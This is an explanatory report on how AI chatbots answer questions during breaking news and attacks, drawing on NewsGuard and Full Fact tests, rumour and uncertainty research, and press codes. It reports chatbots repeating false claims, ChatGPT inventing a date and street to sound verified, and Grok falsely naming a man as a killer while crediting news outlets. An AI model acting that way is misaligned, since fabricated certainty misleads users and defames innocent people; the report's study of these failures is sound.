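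The rate was a little over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May, but the public page for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate. In August 2026, Huo reported, chatbots did better than search engines on 30 questions about foreign propaganda that NPR and NewsGuard asked them. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells data to AI companies and advertises its own assistant, NewsGuard AI, by pointing to the failures of others. That is a reason to look closely at its published methods, more than a reason to ignore the results.

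The June 2025 round is the most relevant to breaking news. Israel and Iran had gone to war that month, and a gunman had shot two state lawmakers in Minnesota. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, attribute the month's high rate to such events, because false claims spread before reliable reports existed. This explanation is plausible, but the figures can't establish it, because ten claims are a small sample and the rate was even higher in August.

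People on social media falsely claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran, and offered a screenshot from a flight-tracking site as proof. Six days later NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated the claim as fact. *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had also reported it, so a chatbot that trusted only established outlets would still have got this wrong. NewsGuard's analysts checked the claim by looking up the flight histories and emailing the tracking company, but an assistant that only reads what others have published can't contact the company.

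The difference in questions explains most of the gap between 90% right and a third wrong. Suzgun and colleagues drew theirs from everything the BBC reported, and most news isn't the target of organised lies. NewsGuard asks only about subjects on which somebody has spread a false claim, and two out of three of its prompts push the chatbot towards that claim. On the BBC questions, chatbots did almost as well in Russian as in English, but Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found that chatbots failed on more than half of NewsGuard's prompts in Russian, counting non-responses as failures. The chatbots' command of Russian is unlikely to explain this difference. More likely, a great many Russian pages repeat the claims that NewsGuard chose.

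Questions about an unfolding tragedy fall somewhere between the two. Where the shooting happened is an ordinary news question, but a false answer to who did it may appear within the hour, and many people will ask leading questions about it.

The results are closer together when assistants write their answers freely and the questions are mostly neutral. About 30% of such answers in the BBC-based test were wrong, and the broadcasters found serious inaccuracies in 20% of the answers they checked.

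### Pictures, and what a published correction does

From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models on claims it was about to write about. Its reporters asked the chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. The first answers show how chatbots respond when a rumour is spreading and Full Fact has not yet published its check.

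In five months the charity recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. It did not say how many questions it had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated, and some entries on its list cover a mistake that several models made. The list is most useful for showing what kinds of mistakes occurred. Of the 33 errors recorded before publication, 27 concerned pictures or footage.

Several errors involved violence or mourning. Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake photo of a funeral for Iranian children as real. Two Gemini models wrongly said that a video of people throwing things at police vehicles was filmed in Belfast after a knife attack. Three assistants misidentified a clip of a fire near Glasgow's main station. Grok called it an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv, and a Gemini model called it old footage. ChatGPT matched it to a video that an Israeli outlet had supposedly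 posted on October 26, 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv, details that make the answer sound as if somebody had checked it.

Publishing a fact check often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window changed its answer afterwards, and some models cited Full Fact's articles in their corrections. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real. Grok withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor. In the Bondi Beach case, Grok named Crabtree minutes after an analyst had shown that the article was fake. A correction only helps if the assistant finds it and gives it more weight than the pages that contradict it, and in the first hours fact-checkers may not have written one yet.

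OpenAI and Google objected to the test. Full Fact had used APIs, which let programmers send questions directly to a model. OpenAI said this was not the usual ChatGPT experience, and that the questions had contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when staff tried them.

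OpenAI's point about links is serious because a model that can't open a post must answer from the question alone. Some of these mistakes may therefore be guesses about pictures the model never saw, which would make them poor evidence of how well it reads pictures. Guessing would still be a fault, since a model that can't see a picture should say so instead of naming a street.

Google's objection is weaker because its staff tried the claims after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks were already online for Gemini to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that made several errors, was also part of Google's newest generation at the time.

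Suzgun and colleagues also used developer interfaces, so if those are a poor guide to what the public sees, their good results are too. They switched search on for every question, so their scores don't count cases where an assistant fails to search when it should, as ChatGPT probably did when asked about Maduro.

### How near the tests come to the first hours

None of these researchers published a separate score for attacks or disasters. Suzgun and colleagues came closest in time, with questions about events reported the same day, but each question was based on a finished BBC article. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers Grok's public replies during the opening days of the war, which its researchers judged inaccurate and inconsistent. But that was one assistant on one social network, and a war gives people far longer to ask questions than a shooting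 that is over in ten minutes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer generations of models since these tests. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. Suzgun and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and two Gemini 3 models, and NewsGuard's last two rounds included GPT-5.2. Given the improvement since 2022, today's assistants probably do better on plain questions about the day's news. It is less clear that better models will fix the remaining errors, because most errors on same-day news came from search, and no model can retrieve a statement that the police have not yet made.

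Hardly anyone has measured the tone of assistants' answers. The EBU's journalists scored accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether an assistant wrongly attributed opinions to a broadcaster. When Gemini answered a French question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it quoted a lewd joke from a satirical radio programme. The journalists called the tone inappropriate, but their scoring had no category for it.

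## What does crisis-communication research say about speaking before the facts are known?

Researchers have studied what public officials should say in the first hours of a disaster, how rumours spread before the facts are known, and what happens to trust and belief when an early statement turns out to be wrong. Their work supports, in particular, stating exactly what nobody knows yet and not passing on a suspect's name that police haven't confirmed. Most of this research concerns officials and journalists, so applying it to an AI assistant is usually an inference.

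### The CDC's framework

The best-known guidance is Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC), a framework that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes as a manual for people who speak for organisations responding to an emergency. Barbara Reynolds of the CDC and Matthew Seeger, a communication researcher, set out the underlying model in 2005. It combines advice on explaining a familiar danger, such as smoking, with advice on speaking for an organisation caught up in a sudden crisis.

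The introduction to CDC's *CERC* manual (2018) divides an emergency into four phases. During preparation, officials draft messages and decide who must approve them. In the initial phase, they express sympathy, explain simply who is at risk, tell people what to do and describe the response. In the maintenance phase, they give more background, advise particular groups and deal with rumours. In the resolution phase, they review how they did. The resident of Ostrand who asks about the station an hour after the shooting does so in the initial phase.

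The CDC sets out six principles for communicating throughout a crisis: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first can conflict with being right, because facts take time to check. The CDC resolves this by treating an incomplete statement as right if it is open about the gaps. A first message should therefore cover what officials know, what they don't know, what they are doing to find out, and how they will provide updates.

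At 6:40 p.m. the Ostrand police might say that somebody has fired shots in the station and that people should stay away. They might add that they don't yet know how many people are hurt or who fired, that officers are searching the building, and that they will make another statement at eight. This is very little information, but it is all accurate, and it tells people when to check for more.

The psychology chapter of CDC's *CERC* manual (2014) explains why officials should speak quickly. People under stress simplify what they hear, interpret unclear messages to fit what they already believe, and look for confirmation before they act. If they hear nothing, they speculate. They may also accept the first message they hear and judge later ones against it. The chapter also advises officials not to promise results they can't control. For example, they can promise to do everything possible to find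 an attacker, but not that they will catch him.

The CDC calls its manual evidence-based, but parts of it read more like accumulated experience. The World Health Organization (WHO) based its 2017 guideline on systematic reviews. It strongly recommended that authorities state "what is known and not known at a given time", and rated the evidence for this as moderate. WHO's panel made strong recommendations on moderate or even low-quality evidence where experience suggested a clear benefit, so "strong" describes the panel's confidence more than the quality of the studies. Both organisations were writing mainly about health emergencies, in which people may need advice for weeks on how to protect themselves.

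### How rumours fill the gap

In their classic 1947 account, based on studies of rumours in wartime America, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour depends on how important the subject is to people, multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. If either is zero, there should be no rumour. An attack on a railway station is both important and ambiguous. Nobody can make it unimportant, so the only way to reduce rumour is to reduce the ambiguity.

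Allport and Postman offered the formula as a way of thinking about rumours and did not derive it from measurements. Later researchers argued that anxiety and a rumour's plausibility matter too. Allport and Postman did run experiments on how stories change, in which one person described a picture to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. The descriptions became shorter, kept a few striking details, and shifted towards what the tellers expected.

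Something similar happened on Twitter after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013. That evening NBC News reported that an eight-year-old spectator had died. The child was a boy, but about 45 minutes after the report somebody tweeted that an eight-year-old girl had been killed while running the race, and within minutes another user had attached a photo of a girl in a running event.

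Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, collected about 10.6 million tweets from the six days after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. They picked three false rumours, found tweets about each by keyword, and sorted those tweets into misinformation, corrections and other.

| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
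| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US special forces or security contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| The missing student Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections tended to rise and fall with the rumour, but they were far fewer and often came later. People kept sharing the story about the girl at a low level after the corrections had died away.

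The Tripathi rumour is the closest parallel to the false names that Grok repeated after the killing of Charlie Kirk. Tripathi was a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. On April 18 the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects, and within hours a few people on Twitter, including a former classmate, said he resembled one of them. Until 2 a.m. they and others posted one to three tweets a minute about it, mostly speculation. Then two users falsely claimed that Boston police had named him, one of them citing the police scanner. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m. the rate rose from 40 tweets per ten minutes to 4,690, and some traditional news outlets repeated the claim. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing, but his body was not found until April 23.

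The FBI named the real suspects at about 6:45 a.m., and the rumour collapsed within hours. That fits Allport and Postman's account, since the announcement removed the ambiguity. The rumour about special forces came back even after police had caught the surviving bomber. Its believers thought the government was behind the attack, so a government announcement did not settle the question for them.

These ratios count tweets, so they don't show how many people read or believed a rumour. The search for the story about the girl used the keywords "girl" and "running", so it would have missed a correction that said only that the photo was fake. An earlier study of tweets after the 2010 earthquake in Chile found roughly as many denials of false rumours as endorsements, so 44 to 1 is not typical of every disaster. But an assistant that searched Twitter at 3 a.m. that night and counted the posts on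 each side would have reached the wrong answer, because thousands of posts named Tripathi, some citing the police, and few denied the rumour.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces people's trust only slightly, and that the size of the loss depends on how the uncertainty is worded. Officials and journalists often fear this loss of trust.

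The most careful experiments are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some read only that figure, some also read a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others also read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

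Across the four online experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. An effect of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range lowered it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Lower trust in a number isn't necessarily bad, because people who learn that a figure is rough ought to rely on it a little less. The risk for a communicator is losing readers' trust in the source, and that trust held up well. Outside the laboratory, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with a range, with the word "estimated", or with neither. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the others did.

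Adding the word "estimated" to a number had almost no effect on anything measured, including how uncertain people thought the number was. Small hedges like this may protect the writer without telling the reader much. If "reportedly" works the same way, an assistant that adds it to a rumour does little to warn readers that the rumour may be false.

Later research mostly agrees. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two experiments, the first with more than 10,000 people. Vague statements again made information seem less trustworthy than ranges did, but they harmed trust in the source in only one of the experiments. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of those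 studies had found no effect.

The effect of expressing uncertainty also depends on its type. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09), while reporting that experts disagreed had a small negative effect (0.12). Both effects are so small that they should hardly influence what an assistant says about conflicting casualty counts.

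An average effect close to zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose trust in a source that expressed doubt about evidence supporting their own view. The resident of Ostrand who blames anarchists might lose trust in the assistant if some early evidence pointed to anarchists and the assistant called it weak. However, Van der Bles and colleagues had earlier found that reactions did not differ by attitude in this way when they tested immigration figures on a national sample, so it is unclear how often this happens.

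False certainty does harm when the facts change, as they do during an unfolding event but did not in any of those experiments. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested this on 328 British adults in November 2020, before the effectiveness of the real COVID-19 vaccines was widely known. Half read an imaginary government announcement that a vaccine was 60% effective. The other half read that its effectiveness was between 50% and 70%, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then read that, a week later, the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

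Both groups trusted the government representative equally at first. After they heard the new figure, trust fell in both, but it ended 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had heard the confident version. That group's intention to get vaccinated also fell more. The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range. It seems to have helped because it prepared people for a change, not because it was more accurate.

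The study was small and the week's delay was imaginary. The cautious message also combined a range, a reason and several vague phrases, so it is unclear which of them helped. A larger experiment, *When evidence changes* by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, had a similar result. It gave 800 people a fictitious health authority's statement that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Admitting uncertainty in the statement protected trust when the finding was later overturned.

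The advice to give a range needs adapting for casualty counts, which are not statistical estimates. If a hospital reports two deaths and police report five, "between two and five" would be misleading, because the true number may be higher than either. Giving each count with its source and time is more honest. When the missing fact is not a number, such as the gunman's identity, there is no range to give, but "Police have not named a suspect" is still much more specific than "details are still emerging", which resembles the vague sentences that lowered trust. These experiments did not compare specific and vague statements about missing facts, so preferring the specific one is a reasonable guess.

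### Why a correction doesn't undo a false name

People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, such as what caused the thick smoke.

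The correction worked much better when it came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. This is plausibly because people want a complete story, and if a correction removes the cause without replacing it, the old cause is still the best explanation they have.

In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies, with more than 6,500 participants, of how much false claims still influence people after being corrected. On average, corrections removed most of a claim's influence but not all. They worked better when they came from whoever had made the claim, and less well when the claim had been credited to a believable source, people had heard it several times, or the correction was delayed.

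Falsely naming a suspect is therefore close to the hardest kind of error to correct. Until police identify someone else, people correcting it can say only that this man didn't do it, not who did. After Grok falsely named Michael Mallinson as Kirk's killer, that question stayed open until officials announced a suspect. Grok had also attributed the claim to well-known news outlets, which would have made it harder to correct.

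A hedged accusation can still harm the person it names. In a 1981 study, Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about named individuals, including one that asked whether a man had links to the Mafia. The question lowered readers' opinion of him, and a headline denying the link did too, though less. An answer such as "some posts claim it was Mallinson, but this is unconfirmed" could do similar damage with a reader who had never heard his name.

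Most people gain very little from learning a name a few hours early, because they can't check it and have no use for it. The exception is a manhunt in which police publish a name or photo so that the public can help or keep away. An assistant can then pass it on and attribute it to the police, but otherwise it should not introduce an unconfirmed name. Newsrooms have reached similar rules for their own reasons.

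If the user has already brought up the name, avoiding it would leave the rumour uncorrected. Experiments have mostly failed to find that repeating a false claim in order to deny it strengthens it, as some communicators once worried. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2017 that corrections worked better when they restated the false claim than when they left it out. So an assistant can address the name directly. It can say that no police statement supports the claim, explain where the claim seems to have come from if it knows, and add what police have said about the search. This gives the user at least part of an account to replace the rumour.

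### What carries over to an assistant

The CDC wrote its manual for organisations that are running the response. They have information that nobody else has, so they can inform people by speaking early. An assistant has only what others have published. If it goes beyond that to be first, it is guessing and may contradict the police. The CDC considers conflicting messages a serious problem, and its *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, a checklist for spokespeople, attributes panic more to them than to bad news.

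The advice to be right and credible applies easily to AI assistants, as does the advice to separate what is known from what is unknown. Where an official would say what "we" are doing, an assistant can report what the police say they are doing. It should pass on official safety instructions, such as to avoid a station, but not invent its own. Unlike a police spokesman, it doesn't have to defend the official version. Officials' first account of the Uvalde shooting was wrong, and an assistant that had attributed each claim to them would have had less to retract than one that had stated the claims as fact.

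A spokesman gives everyone the same message, while an assistant answers one person, whose question shows what they have heard. The assistant can correct the rumour about anarchists for a resident who believes it, without spreading it to anyone else. This also makes the advice on names easier to follow. A bot that replies in public doesn't have this advantage.

The largest difference is that the CDC's first message depends on a second one following it, and an assistant usually can't send another message after the user has closed the chat. It shouldn't promise to follow up unless the product can do that. Instead, it can say when its information dates from, which facts are likely to change, and when police expect to speak next. If the user returns to the same chat and the earlier answer was wrong, the assistant should say so plainly and give the new fact.

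The finding on false certainty may apply to AI assistants better than it first appears, because people in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues learned the new figure from a research report rather than from the official who had got it wrong. Someone who asks an assistant about an attack and then sees a different death toll on the evening news is in much the same position.

A few researchers have tested AI answers directly, though on other subjects. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 on an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. So a hedge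 can reduce trust in an assistant and still help the user, at least when some of the assistant's answers are wrong.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is encouraging for one-to-one correction, but the model could draw on years of published evidence about most of those theories. An hour after a shooting, an assistant may have only a two-line police statement.

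## Which rules of breaking-news journalism apply to an assistant?

Nearly all the rules of breaking-news journalism apply to an assistant, but it has to follow some of them differently. It can follow the rules about attribution, names, motives and labels almost as written, because they govern what goes into a report. The rules about verification are written for people who can phone a hospital or go to the scene. An assistant can do neither, so it has to rely on people who did and tell the user who they were.

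The best-known American code of journalism ethics belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 2026) attributes the code's 2014 revision partly to the rise of social media. The 2014 version told journalists to verify information before releasing it (SPJ, *SPJ Code of Ethics*). In October 2026, members approved a new version, partly in response to the rapid evolution of AI (Pew Research Center, *The Briefing*). It also covers AI-generated content and fairness in reporting allegations (SPJ Colorado, *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges*, 2026).

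The SPJ code is voluntary, and SPJ Colorado describes it as guidance for journalists and others who gather and share information with the public. An assistant arguably fits that description, but somebody has to be responsible for what it tells people. Under the 2021 text of Norsk Presseforbund's *Code of Ethics of the Norwegian Press*, which the organization has since replaced, an editor is personally responsible for everything the outlet publishes. No editor reads an assistant's answer before the user does, so the company that runs the assistant has to be responsible.

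### Who actually checked?

The BBC News website generally wanted two independent sources before running a story, according to *Breaking News*, older BBC desk guidance in the files of Britain's Leveson Inquiry into the press. Its UK desk sometimes ran a story based on a report from the national news agency alone. Even then, it treated a specific death toll with caution until BBC reporters or calls to the authorities had confirmed it.

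A second source can catch the first one's mistake only if it got the information some other way. Suppose a news agency reports that Ostrand's hospital has counted two deaths, and 30 websites publish the agency's story. An assistant may find eight pages with the same number, but it still has one source, the hospital. Agency bylines, identical sentences and phrases such as "according to" can reveal the copying, but assistants sometimes miss these clues. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a companion to the European broadcasters' study, describes an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake in which Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies.

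*The Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* (2013), a list of nine rules from the New York public radio programme On the Media, advises listeners to distrust stories that cite another outlet. Ian Fisher, then an editor at *The New York Times*, explained that an outlet checks less carefully when it quotes a rival, because it can blame the rival for any mistake. An assistant that quotes such a story is one step further from anyone who checked the facts.

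Two separate sources can also both be wrong. In January 2011, several news organisations reported that Gabrielle Giffords, an Arizona congresswoman, had died after a gunman shot her in the head. She survived, and The Hill's *Whoa, there! Journalism's new code of ethics* gave the mistake as an example of what the 2014 SPJ code was meant to prevent. NPR had two sources, one in a sheriff's department and one in a congressional office, but neither was treating her. Asking whether a source could know is a better test than counting sources. A writer with 16 years' experience of covering mass shooters pointed out in The New Republic that survivors can describe what they saw but have no access to police or hospital information about deaths. An assistant can apply this test using only the text of the report.

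The BBC allowed its desk to rely on a single source if the story attributed the information clearly and said that nobody had confirmed it. According to BBC guidance, "reportedly" was not enough. That fits the experiments in which the word "estimated" barely changed how uncertain readers thought a number was. For the hospital's figure, an assistant might write that Ostrand's central hospital told a local broadcaster at 6:55 p.m. that two people had died there. Given the time, a reader who hears "five" at nine o'clock can tell that the count has grown and that nobody has contradicted the earlier figure. The word "there" allows for deaths at another hospital. If the page gives no time for the figure, the assistant can give the time of publication or say that it doesn't know how old the figure is.

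On the Media explains the stock phrases reporters use to signal how sure they are. "We are receiving reports" means that somebody has claimed something and nobody has confirmed it. "We can confirm" means that several sources agree and the outlet will state it as fact. "We have learned" introduces a scoop, which the outlet may be the first to confirm or may be taking a risk by publishing. A model that shortens "we are receiving reports of a second gunman" to "a second gunman" removes the warning that the claim is unconfirmed. It should also never write "I can confirm" about an attack, because it hasn't confirmed anything itself, but it can say which newsroom has.

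The same handbook includes the rule of thumb that there is almost never a second shooter. That is a good reason to doubt early reports of one, but the Bondi Beach attack had two gunmen. It is better for an assistant to say that police have not confirmed a second attacker than that there isn't one, especially if the user is deciding whether to leave a building.

An assistant has some advantages over a reporter on a deadline. It can compare dozens of reports in several languages within seconds and notice that they all rely on one hospital as their source. It also isn't competing to publish first. But if the police have not answered a question, reading more reports will not supply their answer.

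### Why "police say" is not confirmation

Official statements are often the best early evidence, but they are sometimes wrong. On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The next day, Governor Greg Abbott praised officers for running towards the gunfire and said their quick response had saved lives. Parents who had stood outside soon told reporters that they had begged the police to go in.

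On May 27 the head of the state police said officers had waited in a hallway while children inside the classrooms called 911. The commander had concluded that the gunman was barricaded and no longer attacking. More than an hour passed before officers went in and killed the gunman. Abbott said he had been misled. The corrected account also contained a mistake. The state police first said a teacher had left an outside door propped open, then said she had closed it but it had not locked.

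On May 25, an assistant could have found the story of the fast response on many reputable outlets' websites, but they were all relying on the same officials. Only the attributed version, "the governor said that officers responded quickly", would have stayed true. Attributing a claim shows who vouches for it, but confirming it requires somebody else who was able to check it.

Naming a source does not tell the reader how far to trust it. Police know best which streets they have closed and whether they have arrested someone. They have little reason to misstate either, and people need that information at once, so an assistant should pass it on without repeated caveats. Police are an interested party when they describe their own conduct, so an assistant can then add that nobody outside the force has checked the account, and include a conflicting one from witnesses if a reliable outlet has published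 it.

A model can drop the attribution even when the source is openly political. Yezza and colleagues report that when Copilot was asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, it gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. The same thing could happen to a police statement about a shooting. Saying who controls an official body also helps. Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict* describes a briefing that told BBC staff to mention that Hamas runs Gaza's health ministry when they quoted its statements. This tells readers who is behind the ministry's figures, which may still be the best available.

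### Names of suspects and victims

Fisher told On the Media to be wary of early names because gunmen may carry someone else's identification and officials are often wrong. An unnamed "law enforcement official" is an even weaker source, since Fisher said this could mean anyone from the FBI to "a cop in a car". So before an assistant repeats a name, it should look for a named officer, a published statement or a court document, not just the word "police" in an article. Grok's naming of Michael Mallinson would not have met this standard.

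Publishing a name can do harm even when it is accurate. Norsk Presseforbund asks journalists to take special care over names early in an investigation, and to name somebody only when there is a legitimate need, such as an imminent danger to the public or the chance to clear innocent people. In Denmark, *The Press Ethical Rules* bar journalists from stating that a suspect is guilty before the case is over. An assistant should likewise write "the man police have arrested", not "the gunman", until a court has decided, even when the evidence looks overwhelming.

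Sweden's *Code of Ethics for the Press, Radio and Television* adds that journalists who leave out a name should also leave out the picture, job, age, nationality and other details that could identify the person. This rule matters more for assistants than for newspapers, which control only their own articles. An assistant can combine an age from one report, an employer from another and a street from a third, and so identify somebody whom all three outlets had chosen to protect. British editors call this jigsaw identification. Asking the model not to state an unpublished name would not prevent it, because the model might identify the person without ever stating the name.

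The usual rule is not to name victims until their families know. An assistant can't find out whether the police have told a victim's family, so it should use only names that the police or the family have released. A tribute on social media is not enough, since friends sometimes post before relatives have heard. Police practice on releasing names varies. In June 2026 Norway's police directorate (Politidirektoratet) began consulting on a national guideline on when to release the names of the dead, *Nasjonal retningslinje for utgivelse av navn på omkomne og drepte til allmenheten* (2026). Officials there want the police to work with the press more consistently.

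### Motive and labels

People assign blame before investigators know what happened. After a gunman attacked Republican politicians on a Virginia baseball field in 2017, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* (2017) described journalists and politicians making uninformed judgements and casting divisive blame. An assistant asked why somebody attacked Ostrand station can say what investigators have released, such as a message they found or a charge they brought. It should not guess at a motive based on those of earlier attackers.

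Mentioning a suspect's religion, party or immigration status can also imply a motive, as Grok did when it called Mallinson a registered Democrat. The Danish rule is to mention such details only when they are relevant. Yezza and colleagues found a related error in a Copilot answer, which linked Elon Musk's departure from the Trump administration with the reaction to his alleged Nazi salute as if one had caused the other, though nobody had shown that it did.

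The 2024 killings in Southport, England, are a serious argument against leaving such facts out. That July, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class. Police did not name him because of his age, and a false name spread online along with the claim that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Police said he was born in Cardiff, but rioters attacked a mosque in Southport the evening after the killings. A judge later allowed the press to name him, and in 2025 British police leaders advised forces to consider releasing the nationality and ethnicity of people charged in high-profile cases.

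The relevance of a detail can change, as it did in Southport. The suspect's birthplace didn't explain the killings, but it became worth reporting once a lie about where he came from was putting people in danger. If a user asks about the asylum claim, an assistant should give the police statement. It needn't bring up the suspect's origins when the user asks only what happened.

The word "terrorist" raises the question of motive again, because most legal definitions of terrorism require a political, religious or ideological aim. The BBC's longstanding position is not to use the word without attribution because it believes the word can be a barrier to understanding, according to Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting*. The Reuters handbook has a similar rule. Other newsrooms disagree, and ITV News wrote of "terror attacks by Hamas fighters" without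 attribution. The British government bans Hamas as a terrorist organisation, so critics regard the BBC's caution as a refusal to state a fact.

In the first hours after an attack by an unknown person, the case for caution about the word "terrorist" is stronger, because nobody yet knows the aim. "Gunman" and "bomber" describe what somebody did and will still be right if the motive turns out to be personal. New South Wales police declared the Bondi Beach attack a terrorist incident the same night. After that, an assistant could give users the accurate and useful information that police were treating it as terrorism, without having to judge the motive itself. Refusing to mention the police's decision would have been too cautious.

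### Pictures

On the Media warned in 2013 that big news brings out people who edit photos or pass off old ones as new. An assistant can do part of a fact-checker's job by looking for an earlier copy of a photo and reporting whether a news organisation has verified it. If it finds neither an earlier copy nor a verification, it should say that it can't tell whether the photo is genuine. That would have been better than most of the answers Grok gave after the Bondi Beach attack.

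Norwegian journalists may not alter a documentary photo in a way that creates a false impression. By that standard, an assistant should refuse to "enhance" a police photo of a suspect, even if the user means to help. Permission also matters, because some assistants now show pictures in their answers. In September 2025, Germany's press council reprimanded the website of the tabloid *Bild* over its coverage of a man killed by a crocodile in Indonesia. The site had published an identifiable photo of him without showing that his relatives had agreed, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Vorverurteilungen und Diskriminierungen* (2025).

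### Does coverage of attackers inspire imitators?

There is strong evidence that some attackers copy earlier ones, but only weak evidence that news coverage causes a wave of attacks in the following days. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a model to American data. Like models of earthquake aftershocks, it assumed that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. The raised risk lasted about 13 days. Each mass killing with guns led on average to about 0.3 further ones, and each school shooting to about 0.2. Towers and her colleagues suspected that national news coverage was the cause, but they did not measure it.

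Attacks can cluster by chance, as heads do in a series of coin tosses. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek reported in 2018 that American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 were no more clustered than chance would produce. James Alan Fox and colleagues, who also measured news coverage, found in 2021 that mass shootings greatly increased coverage, but that the coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards.

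Michael Jetter and Jay Walker reached the opposite conclusion after finding that fewer shootings followed days when a natural disaster elsewhere pushed shootings off ABC's evening news. Their method deals better with the problem that shootings cause coverage. But their estimate that coverage caused more than half the mass shootings in their sample is hard to believe, because they counted any incident with at least four people shot, and many of those grow out of private quarrels.

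None of this rules out imitation years later, which Fox and colleagues deliberately did not study. The man who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 copied parts of his manifesto from the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacker's and, like him, broadcast the killings live. Many school attackers have studied the 1999 Columbine shooting.

The evidence on suicide is better. A 2020 review led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler found that suicides rose by 13% in the period after media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. Norsk Presseforbund's committee report, *Rapporten fra 4.9 utvalget* (2023), found no research showing that coverage in Norway had led to more suicides, but concluded from foreign studies that the risk was real. It proposed that journalists report suicide soberly, be cautious early on, and take great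 care over method and place. *Veileder til omtale av selvmord* (2024), a guide from the Norwegian journalists' union, Norsk Journalistlag, applies the early caution to breaking news in particular, but recognises that people may badly need information, for example when a road is closed. An assistant can tell a driver about the closure without guessing why it happened.

For mass attacks, Lankford and the criminologist Eric Madfis proposed that journalists leave out the attacker's name and picture and report everything else. The case for leaving out the name is that many attackers want fame and most readers lose little without it. No study has shown that this prevents attacks. Opponents argue that naming the attacker lets the public trace missed warnings and clears people under false suspicion, as it did when the FBI named the real Boston bombers.

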